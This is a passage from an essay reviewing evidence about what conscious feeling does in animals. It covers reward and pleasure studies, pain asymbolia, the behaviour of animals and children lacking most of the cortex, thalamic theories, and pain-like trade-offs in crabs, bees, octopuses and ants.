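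The morphine result is more important for theories of felt value, because people apparently did not feel the reward itself. If pleasure is the common currency, people should not work for a drug that gives them none. A defender of Cabanac could say that the drug slightly relieved some discomfort that people had not recognized, just as a man can be irritable all morning without noticing. These people also already knew how to obtain the reward, so it is unknown whether they could have learned a new task from rewards they did not notice.

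### Wanting and liking

Cabanac's theory implies that animals pursue things to the extent that they find them pleasant. Berridge has spent decades separating pursuit from pleasure. He calls the motivation to get a reward "wanting" and the pleasure reaction to it "liking", with quotation marks because either process may occur without any feeling.

Berridge measures "liking" in rats by filming their faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. In experiments with Terry Robinson (1998), rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the striatum would not eat and would have starved without tube feeding. But they still licked their lips normally when the researchers put sugar in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine levels worked harder for a sweet reward but did not show more "liking" for it.

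Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) showed that "wanting" can also appear before an animal has any pleasure to remember. They taught rats to expect an intensely salty liquid in the mouth when a lever appeared, and the rats turned away from the lever. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies short of salt, a state the rats had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats immediately approached and nibbled it, although salt had only ever tasted disgusting to them.

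This is a problem for the view that animals learn what to pursue only from past pleasure. It is less of one for Feldman, who could say that the lever made the rats imagine the salt and that, in their new state, imagining it felt good. But the rats' brains could also have combined the memory of the taste with the need for salt without producing any feeling, and the rats would have behaved the same way.

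The separation is less clear in people. Laura Ferreri and colleagues (2019) gave 27 people a drug that raises dopamine, a drug that blocks it, and a placebo, in different sessions. They enjoyed music more on the first drug and less on the second. Dopamine may therefore affect some human pleasures even if it does not change a rat's reaction to sugar.

The evidence counts against the simplest version of Cabanac's theory, in which the pleasure of a reward alone determines how strongly an animal pursues it. It does not show that feeling plays no part, since "wanting" might involve a felt urge. A rat's expression also does not prove that it feels pleasure, because Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren found in 1978 that rats still responded to sweet and bitter tastes with the appropriate movements after their brainstems had been disconnected from the rest of the brain.

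### Pain that does not distress

Pain asymbolia separates the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness. Marcelo Berthier and colleagues (1988) described six patients who developed it after damage to brain areas including the insula, a region folded inside the cortex. The patients could feel painful stimuli, but they did not pull away and showed little or no appropriate emotion. They also seemed unable to learn to escape or protect themselves.

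One would expect this result if unpleasantness makes pain useful. It supports accounts that give felt valence the central role, such as Cabanac's and Veit's. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that the quality of a sensation alone prompts an animal to protect itself. Birch's view can also explain asymbolia, because a pain without negative valence would contain no command to reduce it.

However, the brain damage may have removed unfelt evaluation along with the unpleasant feeling. The patients also failed to react to threatening gestures, which cause no pain. The philosopher Colin Klein (2015) therefore argues that they had lost a more general concern for their bodies. If so, their indifference to pain was one effect of that loss and does not show what unpleasantness does by itself.

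The role of the insula is also uncertain. Justin Feinstein and colleagues (2016) studied a man with extensive damage on both sides of the brain to the insula, amygdala and anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers associate with the emotional side of pain. He still found pain unpleasant. Either unpleasantness depends on other regions, or his brain had come to produce it differently after the damage.

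Experiments on mice can target cells more precisely. Gregory Corder and colleagues (2019) identified a group of neurons in the amygdala that respond to painful stimuli. When the team silenced them, the mice still withdrew a paw by reflex, but they spent less time tending it and trying to escape. This separates detecting an injury from treating it as bad, much as asymbolia does. But both silencing these neurons and the brain damage in asymbolia may remove the evaluation along with any feeling.

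### Life without most of the cortex

Researchers have also removed much more of the brain to see whether evaluation survives. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth can grow up to play, mate and raise young, though less skilfully than other rats. In the 1970s, David Oakley and colleagues found that rats without a neocortex, the part of the cortex that is most developed in mammals, can learn to press a lever for food.

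If experience depends on the neocortex, these rats evaluate actions without experience. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker (2007), however, argues in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* that experience does not require the cortex. To choose an action, an animal needs to combine information about where things are, what its body needs and which movements it can make. The upper brainstem receives all this information and can control the whole body. Merker proposes that it combines the information in a simple model of the animal in its surroundings, and that this model is the basis of experience.

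Some support comes from brain surgery on awake patients. In the mid-twentieth century, the surgeon Wilder Penfield removed large pieces of cortex from patients under local anaesthetic, and they stayed conscious throughout. But Penfield never removed the whole cortex, so the remaining cortex may have been enough to keep them conscious.

Merker also uses an experiment on cats to show that losing an ability after cortical damage does not prove that the ability depended on the cortex. In 1966, James Sprague removed the visual areas on one side of cats' brains, and the cats stopped responding to things on the opposite side. They responded again after Sprague damaged the superior colliculus on the other side of the brain. The midbrain could apparently still guide the cats, but the first injury had upset the balance between its two halves.

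Merker's best-known evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are born with fluid in place of most of the cortex. Merker read thousands of messages from their families and spent a week with five of the children. The children smiled and laughed, fussed when something upset them, and preferred certain people, toys and tunes. Alan Shewmon and colleagues (1999) had described similar behaviour in four older children.

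Critics reply that smiling and crying may be automatic, and that parents may read more into a child's behaviour than a stranger would. Most of the children also have some cortex left, often at the back of the brain, which processes vision. Merker answers that the children usually hear better than they see, although they are more likely to have kept visual cortex than auditory cortex. This suggests that the remaining cortex does not explain their behaviour.

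A harder objection is that when a brain develops without a cortex, its brainstem may take on functions that it does not have in other people. Adults who suddenly lose most of their cortex usually become vegetative. The children might therefore have experience even if the brainstem is not enough for it in a typical adult.

The evidence shows that much evaluation does not require the cortex. It would also show that evaluation can occur without experience if these rats and children feel nothing, but their behaviour does not settle whether they feel anything. Merker's account would support theories in which experience first helped animals choose between needs, and would be a problem for theories that tie the origin of experience to recent cortical abilities. It is compatible with Feldman's account if the brainstem produced the first feelings and the cortex later used them in planning.

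### The thalamus and the two-stage loop

In van Hateren's theory, experience requires a loop between the thalamus and the cortex, which produces estimates and then inverts them. A person who lost part of the cortex would therefore lose some of what they experience, but would still have experiences as long as some of the loops remained. Children with hydranencephaly could have experience if they had enough cortex left for a working loop. A rat without a neocortex should feel nothing, unless another loop had taken over.

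Damage to the thalamus often accompanies a vegetative state, and many anaesthetics affect activity there. van Hateren cites both facts as consistent with the theory. But they also fit simpler explanations, such as the thalamus keeping the cortex active or controlling which information reaches it.

Stimulation gives more direct evidence that the thalamus matters. Michelle Redinbaugh and colleagues (2020) stimulated the central thalamus of anaesthetized monkeys. The monkeys opened their eyes and moved their limbs while still receiving the anaesthetic. Nicholas Schiff and colleagues (2007) implanted electrodes in the central thalamus of a man who had been minimally conscious for six years. Stimulation made him more responsive, and he became able to eat by mouth. In a later trial by Schiff's group (2023), five people with lasting effects of brain injury completed a test of attention and mental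 speed between 15 and 52 percent faster after treatment.

These results show that the thalamus can raise arousal and improve attention, but not that it produces experience. The people in the later trial were fully conscious before the treatment, and the monkeys could not report what they felt.

Zepeng Fang and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity in five patients who already had electrodes deep in their brains as part of a treatment for severe headaches. The patients looked at patterns so faint that they saw them only some of the time, and used eye movements to report whether they had. The intralaminar and medial nuclei of the thalamus responded differently to seen and unseen patterns, and this difference appeared earlier and was stronger there than in the prefrontal cortex. When patients saw the pattern, activity in the thalamus and prefrontal cortex also became synchronized, in time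 with a slow theta rhythm in the thalamus.

This is good evidence that the thalamus helps determine what people consciously see. But part of the signal may come from the act of reporting what they saw. Cabral-Calderin and colleagues mention studies in which activity at the front of the brain decreased when people did not have to report. The patterns also had no value for the patients, so the experiment does not show how experience contributes to evaluation.

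It also does not test the distinctive parts of van Hateren's theory. A theta rhythm is slower than the roughly ten switches a second he predicts, and synchronized activity could help regions exchange information without inverting anything. To support the theory, researchers would have to find two alternating kinds of signal and show that one is an approximate inverse of the process that produced the other.

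No published experiment appears to have done this, or to have disrupted only the stage that inverts the estimates. One possible target is the thalamic reticular nucleus, a thin layer of inhibitory neurons around the thalamus. This layer would subtract one signal from another during the inversion. Researchers have manipulated it in mice to study attention, and van Hateren thinks they could adapt those experiments to study consciousness. They would still need a way to tell whether a mouse had stopped feeling something or had only stopped paying attention to it.

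## Tests in the behaviour of different species

If experience evolved to do a particular job, it should occur in the species that do that job. Fitch and colleagues add that if the job requires a certain kind of neural circuit, those species should also have that circuit, or one that evolved separately to do the same thing. The biologist Bjørn Grinde, for example, thinks that feelings began about 320 million years ago in early amniotes, as a strategy for making decisions. The amniotes alive today are the reptiles, birds and mammals, so frogs and fishes should lack feelings. Cabanac came to a similar conclusion. Other accounts draw the line elsewhere:

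| Account | Proposed role of experience | Animals included | Octopuses | Bees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman | Evaluating simulated actions | Birds and mammals | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Humphrey | Giving an animal a self | Birds and mammals | No | No |
| Cabanac; Grinde | Choosing between actions by how they feel | Reptiles, birds and mammals | No | No |
| van Hateren | Communicating parts of a fitness estimate | Mammals, birds and perhaps some reptiles | Probably not | No |
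| Bidner and Francois | Showing that one is trustworthy | Humans, and possibly other species that cooperate beyond kin | No | Probably not |
| Ginsburg and Jablonka | Unlimited associative learning | Vertebrates, some arthropods, and cephalopods such as octopuses | Yes | Yes |
| Veit | Managing the trade-offs of a complex life | Animals with complex, mobile bodies | Probably | Probably |

Comparing octopuses and bees gives the clearest test between these accounts. Both learn well, and both are only distantly related to vertebrates. Bees live in large families and cooperate mainly with relatives, but most octopuses live alone, and the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, before she can communicate with her young. Good evidence of pain in an octopus would therefore support the accounts based on learning or trade-offs over those based on communication or trust.

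A single conscious species that cooperates only with kin would refute Bidner and Francois's prediction. Ginsburg and Jablonka's prediction is much harder to refute. They do not think that experience requires the kind of learning they describe, so refuting them would mean showing that some animal learns in this way and feels nothing.

Feldman supports his choice of birds and mammals partly with evidence about sleep. He regards dreaming as a form of simulation, and describes birds and mammals as the only non-human animals known to have both non-REM sleep and REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most vividly. However, *Evidence for sentience in reptiles* (Miller, 2025) reviews evidence that reptiles also have an active stage of sleep. Aditi Pophale and colleagues (2023) found one in octopuses. About once an hour, an octopus in quiet sleep twitches and changes its skin patterns for about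 a minute, with brain activity that resembles waking. Nobody knows whether a sleeping octopus simulates anything, but sleep no longer distinguishes birds and mammals from other animals as clearly as Feldman supposed.

### The measurement problem

Testing any of these predictions requires a way to detect experience that does not depend on the theory being tested. No one has such a method, which Mikhalevich calls the measurement problem. If researchers knew what experience was for, they could look for it in lineages that had faced the problem it solves. But to find out what it is for, they need to know which species have it, and that requires reliable signs of experience.

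Tests across species can easily become circular. If researchers treat trading one need against another as a sign of experience, they may survey a hundred species and find that every species with experience makes such trade-offs, but this result would only repeat their assumption.

Mikhalevich describes three strategies for studying experience in other animals, using Birch's names for two of them. A "theory-heavy" approach starts with a theory of human experience and applies it to other animals. If the theory requires language or a mammalian cortex, it rules out bees regardless of how they behave. A "theory-neutral" approach looks for markers of experience without choosing a theory, but then it is unclear why anyone should trust them. Birch prefers a "theory-light" approach, which assumes only that experience helps with certain abilities.

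In Birch's version, researchers would first find out which abilities people lose when they are not aware of a stimulus, then check whether the same abilities go together in other animals, such as bees. If masking a flower's image made a bee lose several of these abilities at once but keep its simpler reactions, the bee would resemble a person who had stopped seeing the flower consciously. This would be better evidence of conscious experience than any one ability. But researchers still disagree about which abilities people lose, as the experiments on learning across a gap show, and the bee may lose them only because the mask removes too much information.

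Another option is to require verbal report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness*, LeDoux regards it as the gold standard and warns against relying on guesses from other behaviour. Cabral-Calderin and colleagues object that this standard misses animals that cannot talk and may wrongly count language models as conscious. Following the philosopher Kristin Andrews, they would start by assuming that many animals have some form of experience. That may be a sensible way to organize research, but the assumption cannot also be evidence for a theory that depends on it.

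The neuroscientist Anil Seth is more optimistic, because scientists once had a similar problem with temperature. They had no correct thermometer to start from, so they had to improve thermometers and the concept of temperature together. But they could put two thermometers in the same water and compare them. Researchers studying humans can compare markers of experience with what people report, but with an octopus they can only compare markers with each other.

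### What animals will give up

Cabanac's laboratory also tested whether pleasure serves as a common scale for different needs in lizards. Balasko and Cabanac (1998), in *Behavior of juvenile lizards (Iguana iguana) in a conflict between temperature regulation*, gave young green iguanas a warm refuge with ordinary food and put lettuce in a cold place outside. The iguanas stayed no longer at the lettuce after eight days without it than after one, so they apparently wanted it for its taste and did not need it. As the air around the lettuce got colder, they visited it less often and spent less time eating.

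Balasko and Cabanac conclude that the iguanas weighed taste against cold on a common scale. The shorter meals could have a simpler explanation. If an iguana always returned to the refuge at the same body temperature, it would have less time to eat in colder air because it would cool faster. This rule would not explain why the iguanas also made fewer trips, unless they had learned how cold it was outside or could feel it from the refuge.

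Cabanac also had physiological reasons for attributing feelings to reptiles but not to amphibians or fishes. His group found that handling made lizards and turtles seek warmth and raise their body temperature, a response he called emotional fever. The group did not find it in toads or goldfish, but Sonia Rey and colleagues (2015) later found it in zebrafish. After 15 minutes in a net, the fish spent more time in warm water than undisturbed fish did. Either some fishes have feelings or emotional fever is a poor sign of them, and either possibility weakens Cabanac's argument.

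Hermit crabs have been especially useful because they depend on empty snail shells for protection and rarely leave one without another to move into. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reviews a series of experiments in which researchers gave crabs electric shocks inside their shells. In the first, the researchers increased the voltage every two seconds. Crabs in a preferred kind of shell left at 17.7 volts on average, and crabs in a less preferred kind left at about 15.0. When other crabs received ten equal shocks of 8 volts, far fewer left, but more still left the less preferred shells.

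Another experiment tested whether the danger of being eaten changed how crabs responded to shock. The voltage rose by 1 volt every ten seconds, up to 25 volts. When the water contained no added smell, 95 percent of the crabs left their shells, compared with 80 percent when it contained the smell of a harmless animal and 41 percent when it contained the smell of a predator.

Shore crabs normally run into a dark shelter and stay there. *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light* reports an experiment in which researchers shocked some crabs at the entrance, using 6 or 12 volts, and varied the brightness outside. Only crabs that received 12 volts came out again. In later trials, crabs entered less often after the stronger shock and more often when the light was bright.

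*Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* describes similar results in fish, which weigh avoiding a shock against being near a companion or getting food. Trade-offs therefore do not distinguish reptiles from fish or crabs, although Cabanac's and Grinde's accounts might suggest they would.

### Bees at a hot feeder

A crab deciding whether to leave its shell is being shocked as it decides. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) instead designed a choice that bees could make from memory. They tested 41 bumblebees, one at a time, with four feeders. Two feeders of one colour always held a 40 percent sugar solution, and two of another colour held 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent, depending on the group. Each bee first fed while all the feeders were at room temperature. The team then heated the pads under the two feeders that always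 held 40 percent to 55°C, which is hot enough to be harmful.

When all four feeders held the same solution, heat reduced the hot feeders' share of the bees' visits from 50 to 30 percent. When the cool feeders held weaker solutions, the bees visited the hot feeders more often. Landings without feeding fell by more than half from the first trip to the last, which suggests that the bees had learned to choose by colour or position and no longer had to test each feeder.

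The central result is that the sugar in the cool feeders affected the bees' choices more once the other feeders were hot. The evidence is modest, since chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4 percent of the time. Bees whose cool feeders held only 10 percent sugar had also already formed a strong preference for the colour that was later heated, while bees with 40 percent sugar in every feeder had no reason to prefer either colour. Some of the bees' tolerance of heat might therefore have been habit. Heating the feeders from the start for half of the bees would help to test this.

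### Central evaluation or an adjustable reflex

Elwood argues that trade-offs cannot be reflexes, because a reflex should be the same whatever else the animal needs. But the strength of a reflex can vary. A person carrying a hot dish can often hold on until they reach the table, because signals from the brain can weaken the withdrawal reflex in the spinal cord. A hermit crab might follow either of these rules:

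Adjustable reflex: leave if the voltage is above T, where T is higher in a better shell

Evaluation: leave if the harm from the shock is greater than the value of the shell

Both rules can reproduce the average results exactly, so one trade-off alone is not enough to distinguish them. The first rule does so if T is 15.0 in a poor shell and 17.7 in a good one, and the second does so if the values of the shells match those voltages.

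*A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes to the Welfare of Crustaceans* reports that hermit crabs in good and poor shells first flinched at the same voltage and differed only in when they left their shells. A difference in sensitivity to shock therefore does not explain the difference in leaving. Crabs that stayed in their shells after weak shocks were also quicker to approach and enter a new one, even a day later, so this cannot be an immediate reaction to the shock.

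Shore crabs can also change where they hide. Crabs that were repeatedly shocked in one of two shelters tended to return to it at first, but later became more likely to try the other. When researchers offered the shelters one at a time, however, the crabs did not learn to distinguish them. They could use a past shock to guide some choices but not others, which fits limited learning better than a complete evaluation of every option.

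Tracing the neural circuit is even more informative. In *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict*, Bodas, Demirci and colleagues (2026) tested fruit flies that had to cross a floor that gave 75-volt shocks to reach yeast. About 70 percent of flies starved for a day crossed within five minutes, but few well-fed flies did. Starved flies stayed put if they could not smell the yeast, so hunger did not simply make them indifferent to shock.

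The team found a group of about four neurons on each side of the brain that make flies avoid shock. Silencing them made flies cross whether or not they were hungry. In a hungry fly, a chemical signal strengthens the response of another set of neurons to the smell of food, and those neurons inhibit the avoidance neurons. When the team activated neurons that produce the hunger signal, well-fed flies crossed too, but only if they could smell food.

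This circuit is in the brain and combines hunger with smell, so in one sense it evaluates centrally. It also works by turning down an avoidance response, much like an adjustable reflex. A process can therefore be both central and reflex-like, and showing that a trade-off depends on the brain does not show that the animal compares values on a common scale.

Kondakath, Messinger and colleagues (2025) found in *Caterpillars suppress nocifensive behaviours during the quiescent 'sphinx' state* that tobacco hornworms curl the front of the body after a gentle disturbance and then react less to harmful stimuli. The caterpillar needs its brain to enter this state. But it also reacts less to harmless touches, so its brain may be reducing responses in general without weighing harm against anything.

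If an animal compares harms and benefits on a common scale, its choices in two trade-offs should predict its choice in a third. Suppose a crab will tolerate 3 more volts to keep a good shell instead of a poor one, and 2 more volts to avoid going out where it smells a predator. On a common scale, the better shell is worth more than avoiding the predator, so a crab that had to choose between them without any shock should keep the good shell and accept the danger. If the crab instead adjusted its reaction to shock separately for shell quality and predator smell, the first two results would not predict this third choice. The crab and bee experiments each set one harm against one benefit or danger at a time, so they did not test this prediction.

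Even an animal that passed a trade-off test would show only that it weighs its needs on a common scale. The simulated fish with three needs also did this, using numbers in a program. Trade-offs are therefore better evidence about how an animal decides than about whether it feels anything.

### Wounds and places to avoid

Robyn Crook (2021) looked for signs that an injury remains unpleasant to octopuses after their first reaction. She injected dilute acetic acid under the skin of one arm and kept each octopus in the chamber it had preferred earlier. The octopuses later avoided that chamber, while octopuses injected with harmless salt water did not. The octopuses given acid also groomed the injection site with their beaks for a long time and removed a small patch of skin.

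Crook then tested whether relief was rewarding. After an injection of acid, octopuses came to prefer a chamber in which they received lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Octopuses not given acid did not develop this preference, so lidocaine was apparently not pleasant in itself. Recordings from the nerves between the arms and the brain showed prolonged activity after the acid, and lidocaine stopped this activity.

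An injured octopus learning to avoid a chamber and preferring relief is stronger evidence of pain than a trade-off with an immediate shock. Grooming alone might be a local response, because most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, which can perform many movements without the brain. But an arm cannot learn which chamber to avoid. The preference for relief also suggests that the injury put the whole animal in a lasting bad state.

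The groups were small, and the octopuses might have been in this state without feeling it. Temporal-difference learning can reproduce both results if the damage signal counts as a negative reward. The algorithm then assigns a low value to a chamber where the signal starts and a higher value to one where it unexpectedly stops. But if a mammal did all of this, most researchers would conclude that it was in pain. Anyone who doubts that the octopus was in pain needs a reason to treat it differently from a mammal, such as its lack of a cortex, and that reason will come from a theory of experience.

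Some crustaceans also attend to injuries. *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research* describes prawns that rubbed an antenna against the tank after researchers brushed it with acid or alkali. The prawns rubbed only the affected antenna, so they could tell where the harm was.

The evidence in bees is more mixed. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* reported that injured honeybees did not choose a morphine solution more than uninjured ones did, but this means little if morphine does not relieve pain in bees. The paper also reported no known cases of bees grooming an injured part of the body for long. Researchers have since found that bumblebees groom the particular spot that heat has damaged.

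Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026), in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*, tested whether injury has lasting effects in black garden ants. Uninjured ants avoid a floor at 38°C but prefer one at 32°C to room temperature. The team cut off or burned the end of one leg, then put the ants on a plate that gradually warmed. Four days later, ants with a cut leg sped up at 36°C, while uninjured ants sped up at 38°C. Burned ants sped up only at 40°C, but they began spending more time moving at a lower temperature than uninjured ants did.

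People with nerve injuries can find mild warmth painful, and the ants with a cut leg reacted in a similar way. But increased sensitivity may come from changes in neurons that do not involve feeling. In fruit flies, a leg injury kills inhibitory neurons in the nerve cord, which makes the escape circuit easier to trigger. The ants' behaviour is weaker evidence than the octopuses' choice of a chamber because it does not show that the ants found the lasting state unpleasant or would act to end it.

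If octopuses feel pain, experience can evolve without social life. This would rule out Bidner and Francois's account as a general explanation, and van Hateren's would apply to only some animals. Humphrey's account would also be wrong about octopuses, and so would the view that feelings began in amniotes.

### What a crow reports

Whereas pain experiments test for good and bad feelings, Andreas Nieder, Lysann Wagener and Paul Rinnert (2020) studied visual experience in two carrion crows. They trained the crows to report whether a faint mark had appeared on a screen. After a short delay, a coloured signal indicated whether the crow should answer "yes" by moving its head or by keeping still. The crow could not plan its response during the delay because it did not yet know which response would be correct.

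Some marks were so faint that the crows reported them on some trials and missed them on others. The researchers recorded single neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, an area at the back of the bird's forebrain. Just after a mark appeared, the neurons' activity depended mostly on the mark's brightness. During the delay, it depended more on whether the crow was about to answer "yes" or "no", so it could differ between trials with the same faint mark.

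One of the main signs researchers use to find the neural basis of experience in people is brain activity that matches what a person reports rather than the stimulus. The crow result shows that such activity does not require the layered cortex of mammals. Mikhalevich explains that biologists long underestimated birds because they expected intelligence to depend on a brain built like ours. They now think this area of the crow brain does a similar job to the mammalian prefrontal cortex, although the two evolved separately.

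The activity might still represent a decision without any experience. The crow had to remember "yes" or "no" during the delay, just as a machine that detects faint marks would have to store its answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence of access in birds, but it is evidence of experience only if access and experience occur together. The mark also had no value of its own, so the neurons' activity provides little evidence about how crows evaluate actions.

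Most of the accounts in the table already include birds, so the same kind of experiment would be more useful in a bee or an octopus, if researchers could train one to report faint marks and identify the right neurons. Neural activity that matched the animal's reports would weaken one reason for excluding it, but LeDoux would presumably still require a verbal report.

### Morgan's canon

In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that one should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one explains it just as well. This rule still shapes these disputes. Morgan's dog, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him discover the trick by accident and slowly improve at it, but a visitor who saw only the finished trick might have thought that Tony understood latches.

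Feldman applies Morgan's canon to octopuses and insects. For example, moths can recognize a flower's colour in changing light, but the circuits of the eye and brain explain this without any experience like ours. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* applies similar reasoning to bumblebees that accepted ambiguous options more often after an unexpected drop of sugar. This could be optimism, but increased appetite would also explain it.

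The canon works well when the two explanations predict different behaviour. If Tony had understood latches, he should have managed an unfamiliar one quickly. Increased appetite and optimism might also predict different behaviour, for instance in how a bee reacts to danger. But explanations based on felt and unfelt evaluations may predict exactly the same behaviour, and then anyone who applies the canon is choosing between them without evidence.

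It also relies on a scale of higher and lower processes. Godfrey-Smith (2017), in *Animal Evolution and Subjective Experience*, points out that evolution has produced a tree, not a scale. The bee and mammal lineages have been evolving for the same length of time, so a bee is not an early stage on the way to a mammal. Feeling is also not obviously a "higher" process. If Merker is right that it depends on the brainstem, it may be older and simpler than much of what people do unconsciously.

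Perhaps "lower" just means simpler. Mikhalevich's point that simpler theories need not be truer applies here too, and simplicity is hard to define for minds. Three unfelt mechanisms could explain an octopus's grooming, avoidance and preference for relief without attributing pain to it, but a single state, pain, could also explain all three. Which explanation is simpler depends on whether one counts mechanisms or kinds of mental state.

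Godfrey-Smith rejects the sceptical argument that, since people can do each of these things unconsciously, an animal could too. In experiments on unconscious processing, the person is awake and conscious of something else. These experiments may show that someone can do any one of these things without experience, but they do not show that a creature could do all of them at once while feeling nothing.

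Feldman does not apply Morgan's canon consistently. Unfelt processes could also explain a dog's behaviour, yet he thinks nobody seriously doubts that dogs have emotional experiences. He could defend this difference by pointing to the brain structures that dogs share with people, which is a good reason but a different one from Morgan's. He also argues that the abilities of bees and octopuses evolved separately from ours and so are unlikely to tell us much about human experience. That may be true, but it does not show that these animals lack experience, since he himself thinks experience evolved in parallel in birds and mammals.

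Morgan later added that the canon does not rule out a higher process if there is independent evidence that the animal has it. Read this way, the canon is a reasonable demand for better experiments. Crook's use of lidocaine is a good example, because it tested for an effect that pain would have but a simple reaction to injury would not.

### What repeated evolution could show

Godfrey-Smith identifies three groups in which complex behaviour and large nervous systems evolved: vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods. Their last common ancestor lived more than 540 million years ago and was probably a simple, worm-like animal. The separate evolution of similar traits, called convergence, is usually good evidence that the trait is useful. For example, eyes that form a sharp image evolved three or four times, in animals that move around and need to see where things are.

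Flexible learning and evaluation probably also evolved more than once, which suggests that they helped the animals that had them. To draw the same conclusion about experience, researchers would have to observe it separately from these abilities. If they infer that octopuses feel pain because octopuses evaluate and learn, they can expect to find experience wherever they find these abilities.

Even if researchers solved this problem and found experience in all three groups, three would be a small sample. A feature with an even chance of appearing in each group independently would appear in all three one time in eight. The groups also share good eyes, active bodies and large nervous systems, so it would be unclear which of these traits was linked to experience.

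Animals with only some of these features would be more informative. Godfrey-Smith notes that researchers have not found learning from the consequences of actions in spiders, though some spiders see well and behave in complicated ways. Slugs and snails can learn this way to some extent but have simpler eyes. Both claims are tentative, because animals may have abilities that researchers have not found. If the claims are correct, perception and evaluation can evolve separately. Spiders might then have rich sensations but little feeling of good or bad, and slugs the reverse, so the theories would have no single function to explain.

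Experience may also not have evolved independently in bees, octopuses and people. If their worm-like common ancestor already felt something when it approached food or withdrew from harm, they inherited the capacity for experience from it. They would then count as one case of experience evolving, however differently their brains developed afterwards. Convergent evolution would explain why learning and vision became more elaborate, but not why feeling began.

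If experience evolved separately in several species with very different brains, each time alongside the same ability, it would probably not be an accident of mammalian anatomy. But it could still be a by-product that always accompanies the ability without contributing to it.

Lineages that lost an ability might help test whether experience evolved for choosing actions. Cave fishes have lost their eyes because eyes are of no use in the dark. Barnacles swim as larvae and then cement themselves to a rock, so adults no longer have to decide where to go. If experience used resources and helped only with choosing actions, animals that stopped making such choices should tend to lose it, even if they kept much of the nervous system that once went with it. If experience persisted in them, it would either have another use or need almost no resources. This test would first require a way to tell whether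 a barnacle feels anything.
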